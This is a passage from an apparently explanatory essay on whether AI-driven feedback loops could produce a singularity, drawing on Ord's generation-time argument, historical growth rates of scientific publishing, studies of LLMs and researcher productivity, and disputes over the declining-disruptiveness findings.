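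Ord admits that this in-between kind would be a narrow possibility if growth followed a smooth equation, because duplicated effort or harder problems could easily slow it down. But improvements in AI don't arrive smoothly. Someone has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can help produce the next improvement. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and thinks earlier models have neglected it.

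A fixed generation time rules out a singularity, because only a finite number of generations can fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The hyperbola from the first section, which grows by 0.1x² a year, reaches infinity in year 10. If each year's gain arrives all at once at the end of the year, the index has reached only 6.1 by that year. It then grows extremely fast, passing 16,000 in year 15 and 26 million in year 16, but it never becomes infinite.

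Ord proves that a singularity requires two things. Generation times must shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the gains from those generations must add up to more than any fixed amount. Exceeding one requirement can't make up for missing the other. To show how sharp the division is, he compares two imaginary loops:

- In one loop, the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from A = 1, the level after four generations, or about 25 months, is a number with 620 digits. There is no singularity, because the generation times add up without limit.
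- In the other loop, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and adds just 1/n to A. This loop does have a singularity, but it takes about a hundred years to get there, and for the first thirteen it gains only about one unit a year.

Over the next few decades, a feedback loop without a singularity is a far greater concern than the singularity itself. The theorem shows what kind of process could become infinite, but it gives little indication of how much could change in the meantime. Ord warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even if the growth curve keeps the same shape. If AI made progress ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances.

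Falling doubling times are not enough for a singularity either. If the gains per generation keep growing, the doubling time shrinks towards zero even if each generation still takes a year. To know whether a singularity is possible, people would have to measure how long each generation takes.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that this time could come close to zero. Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it, but the gains from this will probably run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Improving the main training of a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms could shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, developers could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still train a model with ten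 times as much effective computing power. They argue that such savings could keep shortening runs, so the need for training would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. That may be right for an explosion in the ordinary sense, but an infinite one would require the savings never to run out.

### The path Ord expects

If generation times can fall a long way but not to zero, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could go through several phases. At first human researchers drive progress, and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally AI approaches some ceiling, and growth levels off.

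Suppose each generation improves AI by 20%. While people do the research, a generation takes 12 months, so AI's capability doubles about every 3.8 years. Then AI starts to do more of the work, and each generation takes 10% less time than the one before. If that could continue forever, infinitely many generations would fit into 120 months, and the result would be a true singularity.

Now suppose that a generation can never take less than a month. Generations stop getting shorter after 24 of them, in about month 110, when AI is 80 times as capable as when the speed-up began. From then on it improves by 20% a month. In month 120, when capability would have become infinite without the one-month minimum, it is only about 410 times its starting level. It keeps growing ninefold a year until it approaches a ceiling.

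The two exponential phases depend on each generation bringing the same percentage gain. If each generation brought the same absolute gain, growth would become linear once the generation time reached its minimum. Ord finds a constant percentage gain plausible but does not claim to have shown it. His phases are therefore a reasonable possibility, but the evidence does not yet favour them over an earlier slowdown.

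### What a finite record cannot settle

Suppose a key measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. These figures could fit at least three patterns. If the measure followed a power law, as in Jones's equation, it would be heading for a singularity. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, Ord calculates that the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite on every date. The growth rate could also rise only for a while and then settle at a higher level, as in Ord's phases.

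A longer record would not solve the problem. In the worked example, AI has gone through 17 generations by month 100 and is 22 times as capable as at the start. The data up to then lie exactly on a hyperbola that reaches infinity in month 120. An observer could not tell from these data that generations will stop getting shorter ten months later without also understanding what limits the speed of each generation.

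Whether growth reaches infinity depends on its entire future path, so any finite stretch of data is compatible with both a singularity and no singularity. Only an assumption about the form of the equation can rule out either outcome, and the data can't establish that this form will continue to hold. Ord accepts that returns above the threshold are some evidence for an explosion and returns below it are some evidence against, but he considers this evidence limited. Near the threshold, small differences in the true values lead to completely different futures, and the available measurements are rough.

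More useful evidence would come from learning how the returns change over time, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main training of their models and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

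## How fast scientific output has grown

Publications provide the longest continuous record of scientific research, though they measure how active researchers have been rather than how much they added to knowledge. Bornmann and Mutz report in *Growth rates of modern science* (2014) that Price took his early figures from papers in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* and from the references listed in the 1961 edition of the *Science Citation Index*. His doubling time of 10 to 15 years corresponds to growth of 4.7% to 7.2% a year, but the 100,000-fold rise he gave for three centuries implies slower growth, with one doubling about every 18 years.

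### Four databases and four periods

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in a later paper also called *Growth rates of modern science*, repeated the count with four large databases: Dimensions (with records from 1665), Microsoft Academic (from 1800), Scopus (from 1861) and Web of Science (from 1900). They estimated the missing early years of the shorter series statistically, so the figures for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries depend on Dimensions alone.

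Their figure for each year counts every publication up to that date. This cumulative total grows at the same percentage rate as yearly output when growth is steady, but it responds slowly when the pace changes. If a literature had been growing by 5% a year and yearly output then stopped rising, the total would still be growing by more than 3% a year a decade later.

On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth is a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. A single line fitted to all the data gives growth of 4.10% a year, doubling every 17.3 years, or roughly a millionfold increase since 1670. Segmented regression lets the line change slope at several dates and finds the dates and slopes that fit the data best. Four segments were enough for the literature as a whole.

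| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Events the authors connect with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 | Newton's physics and the steam engine, up to the Napoleonic wars |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 | Industrial Revolution |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 | Two economic depressions and two world wars |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 | Post-war period |

At the post-war rate, half of all the papers ever published are less than 14 years old.

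The authors matched these periods to historical events after fitting the lines, and they did not test whether the events caused the changes. Some of the breaks may be artifacts of the data. In the physical and technical sciences, the authors found a burst of growth of more than 20% a year between 1793 and 1810 that they say they can't explain. Microsoft Academic's records begin during those years, so the burst could come from joining the databases.

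The effect of the world wars is easier to see in yearly counts, because a few bad years barely change a cumulative total. In *A Century of Science*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2017) found that exponential growth in yearly output broke down twice, around 1915 and 1940. Bornmann and Mutz's earlier data show the same two dips, each followed by a quick recovery to about the pre-war trend line. In Britain the slowdown lasted long enough to affect even the cumulative total, whose growth fell to 2.62% a year between 1940 and 1948, then rose to 6.80% until 1959.

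### One exponential or several

Bornmann and colleagues compared the possible curves using a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. For all publications, a single exponential scored 2,019 and a single logistic curve 2,206. Two exponentials joined together scored 67, and four scored −550. Scientific output has therefore not grown at a constant rate since the seventeenth century.

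The paper also rejects logistic growth, but on weaker evidence. In the physical and technical sciences, the logistic curve fit slightly better than the single exponential, scoring 3,331 against 3,346 (lower is better), though both did far worse than the segmented models. The logistic curve was also fitted only to the whole record, which doesn't test whether growth since 1952 has begun to slow. A cumulative count would hide the start of a slowdown for years. As the arithmetic of S-curves showed, a literature could also be approaching a ceiling without any visible slowdown.

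The record is best described as a series of exponentials whose rates rose, fell and rose again, with the fastest growth in the nineteenth century. The growth rate did not double between the earliest period and the latest, while the total grew about a millionfold. In hyperbolic growth, the rate would have kept rising with the total. There is also no sign of a lasting slowdown by 2018, since growth after 1952 was faster than in the seventy years before.

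### Why cited references give 8 to 9%

Bornmann and Mutz had earlier reached a more dramatic result by counting cited references. Because no database covered the early literature well, they took 38.5 million papers published between 1980 and 2012 and sorted the 756 million references in them by the year of the cited work. The number of references grew by 0.45% a year until about 1750, by 2.35% until the 1920s and by 8.13% until about 2000. Using only the references in papers from 2012 raised the last figure to 9.20%. Growth in each phase was at least three times as fast as in the one before, which looks like the acceleration that supporters of the singularity describe.

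A count of references depends on how many works appeared in a given year and how often later papers cite each of them. Scientists mostly cite recent work, so a typical paper from 1990 collects more references than one from 1960, which makes the literature seem to grow faster than it did. Even a slight preference for recent work can have this effect. If the number of papers grew by 5.08% a year, references would grow by 8.13% as long as each year's papers were cited about 2.9% more often than the previous year's. At that rate, a paper would receive half as many citations as one published 24 years later.

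The bias probably also creates some of the apparent acceleration. Citations to a paper fall off quickly over its first few decades, but a work that people still cite after two centuries is likely to be a classic, and its citation rate changes little in another ten years. The method would therefore exaggerate recent growth much more than early growth. It also produces an implausible decline of about 20% a year after 2000, because the newest papers had little time to collect citations by 2012.

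Ageing doesn't explain every difference between the two methods. For most of the nineteenth century, references grew by only 2.35% a year, while the four databases show growth of 5.62%, and neither paper explains the gap.

The number of papers in Web of Science grew by only 2.96% a year between 1980 and 2012. Bornmann and Mutz think this figure is too low because the database includes only a small part of what scientists publish. But a database can also exaggerate growth by adding journals that already existed. They cite a study by Michels and Schmoch in which the number of articles in Web of Science rose by 34% between 2000 and 2008, with 17 percentage points coming from the growth of science and the other 17 from broader coverage. The post-war estimate of about 5% is more trustworthy than either 3% or 8 to 9% because it comes from a direct count of publications with much wider coverage,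 but it is not accurate to two decimal places.

### Papers per researcher

Dong and colleagues studied 89 million papers and 53 million authors from 1900 to 2015. The yearly number of papers doubled every 12 years, slightly more slowly than the number of people publishing, which doubled every 11. If better tools and more knowledge were speeding up science, each researcher might be expected to produce more over time.

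Those doubling times correspond to growth of 5.9% a year for papers and 6.5% for authors. Over 115 years, the number of papers grew 770-fold and the number of authors 1,400-fold. Papers per author therefore fell by about 45%, which is close to the halving the study reports.

Individual researchers did not become idle. Dong and colleagues found that the average scientist's name still appeared on about two papers a year, as it had in 1900. What changed was the number of names on each paper, which tripled. If two people who used to write two papers each now write two papers together, each still has two papers to list, but the pair's output has fallen from four to two. (With teams three times as large and half as many papers per author, each name should in fact appear on about one and a half times as many papers, so "constant" is only approximate.)

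Bornmann and colleagues discuss a study by Fanelli and Larivière that reached a similar conclusion. It followed more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998 and found that, after adjustment for co-authorship, individual publication rates had not increased overall and had mostly declined. Author counts are an imperfect measure of the research workforce, since 40 to 50% of first-time authors never publish again. Even so, both studies suggest that the literature grew exponentially because the number of researchers did.

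Spending is harder to compare, because long series cover only a few countries. Erdil and colleagues used a growth rate of 5.15% a year for research effort in the United States, which economists usually measure as spending adjusted for wages. The worldwide literature grew at almost the same rate after 1952. In Britain, publications grew by 4.97% a year from the 1780s onwards and the economy by 3.05%. Bornmann and colleagues did not adjust the economic figure for inflation, so the real economy grew even more slowly.

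The number of papers has thus grown at about the same rate as the people and money that produce them. In the growth models, this pattern corresponds to an open loop, where exponential input produces exponential output. The counts give no evidence that earlier output has boosted later output enough for growth to accelerate without more researchers.

### Do language models produce more papers?

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could change how many papers each researcher writes. The best-known estimate comes from *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The team collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences). The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024.

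The researchers inferred language model use from the wording of abstracts because they could not observe it directly. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts written in 2022, before ChatGPT. Comparing word frequencies in the two versions let them estimate what share of the sentences in a later abstract a model had altered. They flagged a paper as assisted if the estimate was above 10%. They treated an author as a user from the month of the first flagged paper, and compared users with similar authors who had no flagged papers.

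After researchers adopted language models, their output rose relative to non-users' output by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The rise was between 43% and 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and between 24% and 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This fits the idea that the models mainly save time on writing in English.

However, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the timing rule can produce an apparent rise in output even if language models have no effect. Suppose papers were flagged at random. An author would be more likely to get a first flag in a month with several papers than in a month with few, so the months before that flag would tend to have lower output than normal. Output would then return to normal, which would look like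 a gain in productivity. In the simplest version, flagging a share p of papers multiplies apparent output by 1/(1 − p). The detector flagged 14.7% of papers, which would create an apparent gain of 17%.

Renault and his co-authors found similar rises when they replaced the detector with neutral keywords, and even when they used data from before ChatGPT. The false gain increases with the share of papers flagged, so it could also explain some of the difference between groups if the detector flags papers by non-native speakers more often.

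Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the problem is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. They tested this in several ways:

- **A random flag.** They flagged papers at random, as often as the real detector did. The rise with the real detector was still about 13% larger, or 20% larger with a stricter threshold.
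- **Separate years.** They identified users from papers posted in 2023, then compared the same people's output in early 2022 and early 2024. It had risen by 17%, or 25% with the stricter threshold. This avoids the timing problem but has no comparison group, so it includes anything else that raised output over those two years.
- **A stricter comparison group.** They compared new users with a group that included people who would start using the models later. The difference was about 7%. The authors regard this as a lower bound, because some of the comparison group also began to benefit.

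Given these results, the association is probably positive but much smaller than the original figures suggested. None of the estimates is presented as causal. Researchers whose output is already rising, perhaps because they have a new grant or more students, may also be the most inclined to try new tools.

Other studies also link language models to higher output. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reviews work by Filimonovic and colleagues, who found that use of the models in the social and behavioural sciences was associated with 15% higher productivity in 2023 and 36% in 2024. They also inferred use from the text, so the same doubts about who adopts the models apply. In *Does GenAI Rewrite How We Write?*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined a different set of 2.1 million preprints up to August 2025 and concluded that the models had accelerated submissions and revisions. They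 looked for a change in the trend after ChatGPT's release, so they can't fully separate the models' effect from other changes around that time.

A gain of this kind raises output but does not necessarily change its growth rate. If half of all researchers each wrote 15% more papers, the yearly total would rise by 7.5%, which is about a year and a half of growth at the post-war rate. Growth would then return to its old pace unless the gains kept getting larger.

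### Polished writing stops being a sign of quality

Kusumegi and colleagues also scored the abstracts of the same preprints for complexity, giving higher scores to longer sentences and longer words, and checked whether each preprint had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance among those with such signs. They found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for about 7,200 submissions to a large machine-learning conference.

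Complex prose used to take effort and a command of the subject, so it gave editors a rough indication of the care behind a paper. A language model can write such prose as easily for weak work as for strong work. Authors with weaker results may rely on this assistance more, so the finding doesn't show that it makes research worse.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most earlier trends in vocabulary, structure and range of topics continued. Of about 14,500 common words, 796 became markedly more frequent after 2022. Others rose and then fell, such as "delve", which was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. Detectors trained on the vocabulary of one model may therefore miss the use of later ones, making the effect of language models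 on scientific output harder to measure.

### The surge in submissions

The four-database series ends in 2018. If the total has kept growing at 5.08% a year, it is now nearly 50% larger than it was then. More recent figures from journals suggest that the number of manuscripts, at least, has been growing much faster.

Dahl (2026), who manages the widely used submission system ScholarOne, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* that journals using the system received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The increase the year before was 17%. At 33% a year, submissions would double in less than two and a half years, but a single quarter is too short to establish a trend.

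Submissions rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, compared with 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Dahl notes that this would fit a wave of low-effort, AI-assisted papers aimed at the journals least able to screen them, but it would also fit legitimate growth in new fields and countries. Part of the difference may also be statistical, because journals chosen for having few submissions in one year will include some that were having an unusually bad year and would tend to recover anyway. The absolute numbers at these journals are also small, since an 81% increase on ten manuscripts is eight more, while a 20% increase on 1,500 is 300.

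Submission counts also overstate the number of new papers, because authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal, where it is counted again. Between 2022 and 2025, decisions on ScholarOne rose by 43%, while desk rejections, in which an editor turns a paper down without sending it to reviewers, rose by 72%. Editors made 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025.

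Dahl's figures imply that acceptances rose by only about 17% over the three years, or 5.3% a year, which is close to the rate at which the literature has grown since 1952. Up to 2025, most of the extra manuscripts on this platform seem to have been rejected, although some may have appeared in other journals or as preprints.

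## Whether knowledge has grown as fast as output

A count of papers gives equal weight to a report of the structure of DNA and a minor correction, so researchers need another measure to find out whether knowledge has grown as fast as output. They have tried measuring the practical results of research, the pattern of later citations, the range of subjects in titles and the opinions of scientists. The lack of an agreed unit of knowledge complicates every attempt.

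### How much progress a researcher buys

The most influential figures come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper by four economists. The *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2020. The economists define research productivity as

research productivity = percentage growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers. The result is the number of such workers the money could have hired, even if some of it paid for equipment. The paper measures progress as a percentage, so a fixed team that raises crop yields by 2% every year has constant productivity, although each 2% adds slightly more to the yield than the last.

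"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses computer chips as its main example. Since 1971 the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, or grown about 35% a year. By 2014, keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971, so each unit of effort produced an eighteenth as much growth. With only as many researchers as in 1971, the number of transistors would have grown about 2% a year in 2014, a rate at which doubling takes 36 years.

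| Area | Period | Growth in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
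| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | fell 5-fold |
| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | fell 4.8-fold |
| Cancer, all publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | fell 1.2-fold |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | fell 25-fold |

For the whole economy, progress means growth in the output that a given amount of labour and capital produces. That growth slowed by less than half between the 1930s and the 2000s, so most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity reflects the increase in research effort. Research productivity halved every 13 years on average.

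In the American data, research productivity fell across the whole economy as well as in the case studies. The case studies alone could not show this overall decline. Research on steam engines may run into diminishing returns, but people then invent electric motors and later computer chips. If new technologies arrived fast enough, research productivity could fall within each one and still hold steady overall. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the national figure would not rule this out if all the extra spending had gone into improving existing products, with no increase in the effort to invent new kinds. They consider this unlikely in a growing economy.

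"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical progress in years of life saved rather than percentages, because American life expectancy has grown linearly since 1950, by a steady 1.8 years per decade. It measures research effort by the number of publications or clinical trials on a disease. For each clinical trial on cancer, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and just over one in 2006. But the figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder.

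They also studied publicly traded companies, using growth in sales, employment or market value as a rough measure of new ideas. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the companies. This evidence is weaker because young companies often grow quickly and then slow down as they fill their markets, even if their researchers are as inventive as ever.

### Steady progress and exploding effort

Sceptics about the singularity have good reason to cite these results. Maintaining the growth in chip density took an exponentially growing research effort, even though the growth looked self-sustaining on a chart. By the same calculation, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

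Progress can still accelerate if effort grows faster than research productivity falls. How long that would last depends on β in Jones's equation, which Bloom and colleagues estimate at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. These estimates imply that each doubling of chip density raises the effort needed to maintain the pace by about 14%, while each doubling of the economy's productivity raises it more than tenfold. Research productivity in chips fell quickly only because chip density doubled more than twenty times.

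Suppose research effort rose tenfold and stayed there, and that this made progress ten times as fast at first. Growth would then slow as the problems got harder. In the economy as a whole, it would return to its old rate once productivity had doubled, but in chips it would not do so until density had risen 100,000-fold.

Because β is low for chips, a closed feedback loop on those terms would accelerate, as shown in the discussion of Bostrom's model. This has not happened, because better chips did not replace the engineers who designed them. The economy's β is much higher, so the result for chips can't simply be transferred to other research.

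### Disputes about ideas and effort

The conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find depends largely on defining an idea as a percentage improvement. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepted that progress is getting harder by this measure but asked why it should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues say that a more accurate title for their paper, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

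Chip research has become vastly more productive if progress is counted in transistors, because density rose about three-million-fold while research effort rose only 18-fold. Measuring progress by percentage growth in density gives the opposite result.

Whether progress is measured in percentages or absolute amounts matters much less for the other cases. The percentage growth of corn yields roughly halved while yields roughly doubled, so farmers gained about as many extra bushels per acre each year as before, but with 23 times as much seed research. The medical figures already use absolute amounts, either years of life or numbers of drugs, and they mostly show a steep fall. In most of these fields, results have lagged behind effort by either measure.

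It is also unclear which research spending to count. For chips, the estimated fall in research productivity ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of each company's spending went towards denser chips. Counting only Intel's spending gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel was a small start-up in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so its spending was bound to grow much faster than the industry's. A post on the blog Nintil raises the possibility that Intel could be driving the overall result, in which case some companies may have become worse at research while ideas stayed as easy to find. However, the main estimate covers about thirty chip companies and eleven equipment makers, and even the lowest industry-wide estimate is an 8-fold fall.

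Duplicated work could account for part of the fall in research productivity. The main estimates assume that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, the 18-fold rise in chip research amounts to only a 4.2-fold rise in useful effort. Productivity still falls under that assumption, but by much less.

Some research also has aims that these measures don't capture. Chip designers have recently worked more on saving energy, and a medical trial may find a treatment that relieves pain without prolonging life. Companies may also fund research mainly to protect their market position, a possibility that Bloom and colleagues raise. If so, part of the decline would come from what people choose to study. The medical estimates have another weakness, since scientists who split the same work into more papers would appear to be making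 more effort.

### The disruption index

Another line of research uses citations to estimate whether new work replaces old work or builds on it. If a discovery makes earlier papers obsolete, later authors should cite the discovery and stop citing its predecessors. If it refines them, later authors should cite both. The disruption index, also called the CD index, turns this into a number between −1 and 1:

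disruption = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

Here F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the new paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the new paper. Most studies count citations over the first five years after publication.

For example, a paper might introduce a new kind of microscope. Over five years, six later papers cite it alone, two cite it together with the older microscope papers in its reference list, and two cite only the older ones. Its score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4. A second paper improves a well-known method. One later paper cites it alone, six cite it together with the original method, and three cite only the original, so its score is (1 − 6) ÷ 10, or −0.5.

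In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported in *Nature* that both were becoming less disruptive. The average score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences between 1945 and 2010. Patent scores fell by 79% to 92% between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field. The wording of papers had also become less varied, with fewer verbs about creating things and more about improving them. But the number of highly disruptive works each year stayed roughly constant, and the average fell because the number of other papers grew so much.

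The index can fall simply because reference lists have grown longer. Suppose the microscope paper also cites a popular statistics paper, and ten later papers on unrelated subjects cite the statistics paper. R rises from 2 to 12, and the score falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although the microscope is just as new. Park, Leahey and Funk tried to adjust for such changes, but critics found a more serious problem in the data.

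### The missing references

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) examines papers for which the database records no references. No later paper can be counted as citing such a paper's references, so B and R are both zero, and a single citation is enough to give it the maximum score of 1. If the database lost the reference list of the second paper in the example, that paper's score would rise from −0.5 to 1.

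A few records without references can dominate an average disruptiveness score, because each one scores 1. Suppose papers with references always average 0.02. If 10% of all records lack references, the overall average is 0.118. If better record-keeping cuts that share to 2%, the average drops to about 0.04, so disruptiveness seems to fall by two thirds even though scientists are doing nothing differently.

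Holst and colleagues found that a bug in the plotting software had dropped 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 from the original study's charts, although its averages still included them. When they removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. This test alone is not decisive, because removing the highest scorers can also hide a real decline. But in a second database, SciSciNet, which includes reference counts, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no references on record. They then checked the original documents of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents.

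In their third test, they shuffled the citations at random but kept each paper's date and its number of references and citations. The average score fell over time in the shuffled data almost exactly as it did in the real data. Because random citations produce nearly the same decline, the decline can't be good evidence that scientists now do less original work.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the critics' data are flawed. The share of papers without references is nearly three times as high in SciSciNet, the critics' database, as in their own data. About a fifth of the records they could check were not research, and the database includes 456 *For Dummies* guides and several *Captain Underpants* books. Such material fell from 40% to 8% of the records between 1945 and 2010, which could produce the pattern the critics found. Of the 100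 papers whose documents the critics had checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, the original study's database, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. Some important papers do cite nothing, including the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen raised the puzzle of quantum entanglement.

The reply is convincing about SciSciNet, but it leaves open how much of the original decline is real. When Park and colleagues reran their analysis with the critics' adjustment for missing references, the score for papers fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. The original averages had fallen by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so the adjusted decline is about a fifth as large. The adjusted figure also accounts for changes in citation habits, so missing references may not explain the whole difference. For patents, the adjusted decline is 0.155, roughly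 half the original.

They describe the remaining decline for papers as about the same as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. This comparison makes the decline sound enormous partly because the scores are so close together, with the average paper at 0.040 and the average Nobel-winning paper at 0.131. They also emphasise that the decline is statistically significant, but with more than 22 million papers, even a trivial change would be.

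A better argument is that the decline also appears in SciSciNet when papers without references are excluded. The average paper's percentile rank among all papers fell by 15.5 points between 1945 and 2010. The response to the shuffling test uses a version of the index that omits R. This version falls in the real data and stays flat in the shuffled data, but the comparison is less informative than it looks because random shuffling leaves hardly any later papers that cite both a paper and its references. The shuffled score therefore stays near 1 in every period.

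Park and colleagues count nearly 100 studies that report declining disruptiveness, based on an inventory they co-wrote in 2026. Some of these studies avoid citations altogether and instead use the text of documents or the rate at which companies displace their rivals. A purely mechanical fall would not explain why a few young or fast-changing fields, including AI, have become more disruptive. However, many of the studies share the same databases and similar indices, so they are not 100 independent confirmations. Papers have probably become somewhat less disruptive on average, but the dramatic fall in the original charts came mostly from the way the index handles references.

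### Crowded fields and the range of ideas

In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans proposed that the number of papers published in a field could slow its progress. They studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers kept their rankings from year to year, and new papers rarely joined them. The top 1% of electrical engineering papers received about 9% of the citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and about 17% when it produced 100,000.

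Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who face too many new papers rely on well-known ones. Reviewers and readers then understand new work mainly by its relation to those papers, and unfamiliar ideas get little attention. If this is right, a field could slow down even with many good ideas left to find. But fields usually grow as they age, so it is hard to tell whether a slowdown comes from too many papers or from having already made the easy discoveries. The most-cited papers may also stay the most cited because they describe methods that researchers still use.

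In the opinion piece *Plea to publish less*, the physicist Singh (2022) gives a related explanation. He argues that the number of fundamental problems is limited and that pressure to publish drives a growing number of scientists towards easy, peripheral ones. Using data from earlier work, he says that papers have grown exponentially while ideas have grown only linearly.

A 2015 study by the information scientist Staša Milojević is often cited for the claim that the range of scientific ideas grows linearly, and a 2018 review in *Science* summarised it that way. She analysed the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, covering between 60 and 130 years. She counted the distinct phrases in the titles of the same number of articles from each period, so that growth in the number of papers would not affect the result. The range of ideas did not necessarily grow in the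 same periods as the number of publications. Articles by large teams also covered a narrower range than the same number by small teams.

Her method can show whether samples of a fixed size have become more varied, but it doesn't count all the ideas in science. Suppose all the concepts in a field are equally common and a sample contains 10,000 phrases. If the field has 10,000 concepts, the sample would include about 6,300 of them. With 20,000 concepts it would include about 7,900, with 40,000 about 8,800, and with 80,000 about 9,400. Each doubling adds less to the count, so the total could be growing faster than linearly even if the measure rises in a straight line. New phrases can also come from fashion, and an important discovery may need no new vocabulary.

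### Asking scientists

In 2018, the physicist Michael Nielsen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published an article in *The Atlantic* for which they asked scientists to compare the importance of Nobel-winning discoveries. Each question presented a pair, such as the neutron and the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. In physics, 93 researchers at leading universities judged 1,370 pairs and rated the discoveries of the 1910s to the 1930s highest. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century did slightly better than those from the first.

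The number of Nobel prizes hardly changes from year to year, so Collison and Nielsen's survey compares the best few discoveries of each period rather than the total amount of progress. The result is still informative, because if scientists were making many times more discoveries of the same quality, the best few should have become more impressive. Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing its most important breakthroughs at a nearly constant rate while using far more people and money.

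Hindsight may favour the older discoveries, however. Physicists have had ninety years to build on the neutron, and nobody yet knows what they will build on recent work. The prizes also leave out whole subjects, such as computer science, that barely existed when physics was at its supposed peak. And a scientist's preference for one discovery over another doesn't show how much more important it is.

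### What "steady progress" means

Research productivity is based on practical results such as yields and years of life, the disruption index on what later authors stop citing, Milojević's count on the variety of subjects, and the survey on the most celebrated discoveries. By most of these measures, results have grown more slowly than the number of researchers or papers. Chips are the clearest exception, but only if progress is measured by the number of transistors rather than by percentage growth. If science were already accelerating itself, we would expect scientists to achieve more per person as knowledge accumulates. Apart from the case of chips, there is little sign that scientists in general have done so.

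The shape of the growth depends on the measure. Chip density has grown exponentially. A constant number of major discoveries each year, as in the survey and among highly disruptive papers, fits the linear progress that Chollet describes only if each discovery adds the same amount. If each one instead makes people 1% more capable, a steady ten discoveries a year would double human capability about every seven years, which is exponential growth. Citations and rankings cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth.

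## Whether the slowest part of research sets the pace

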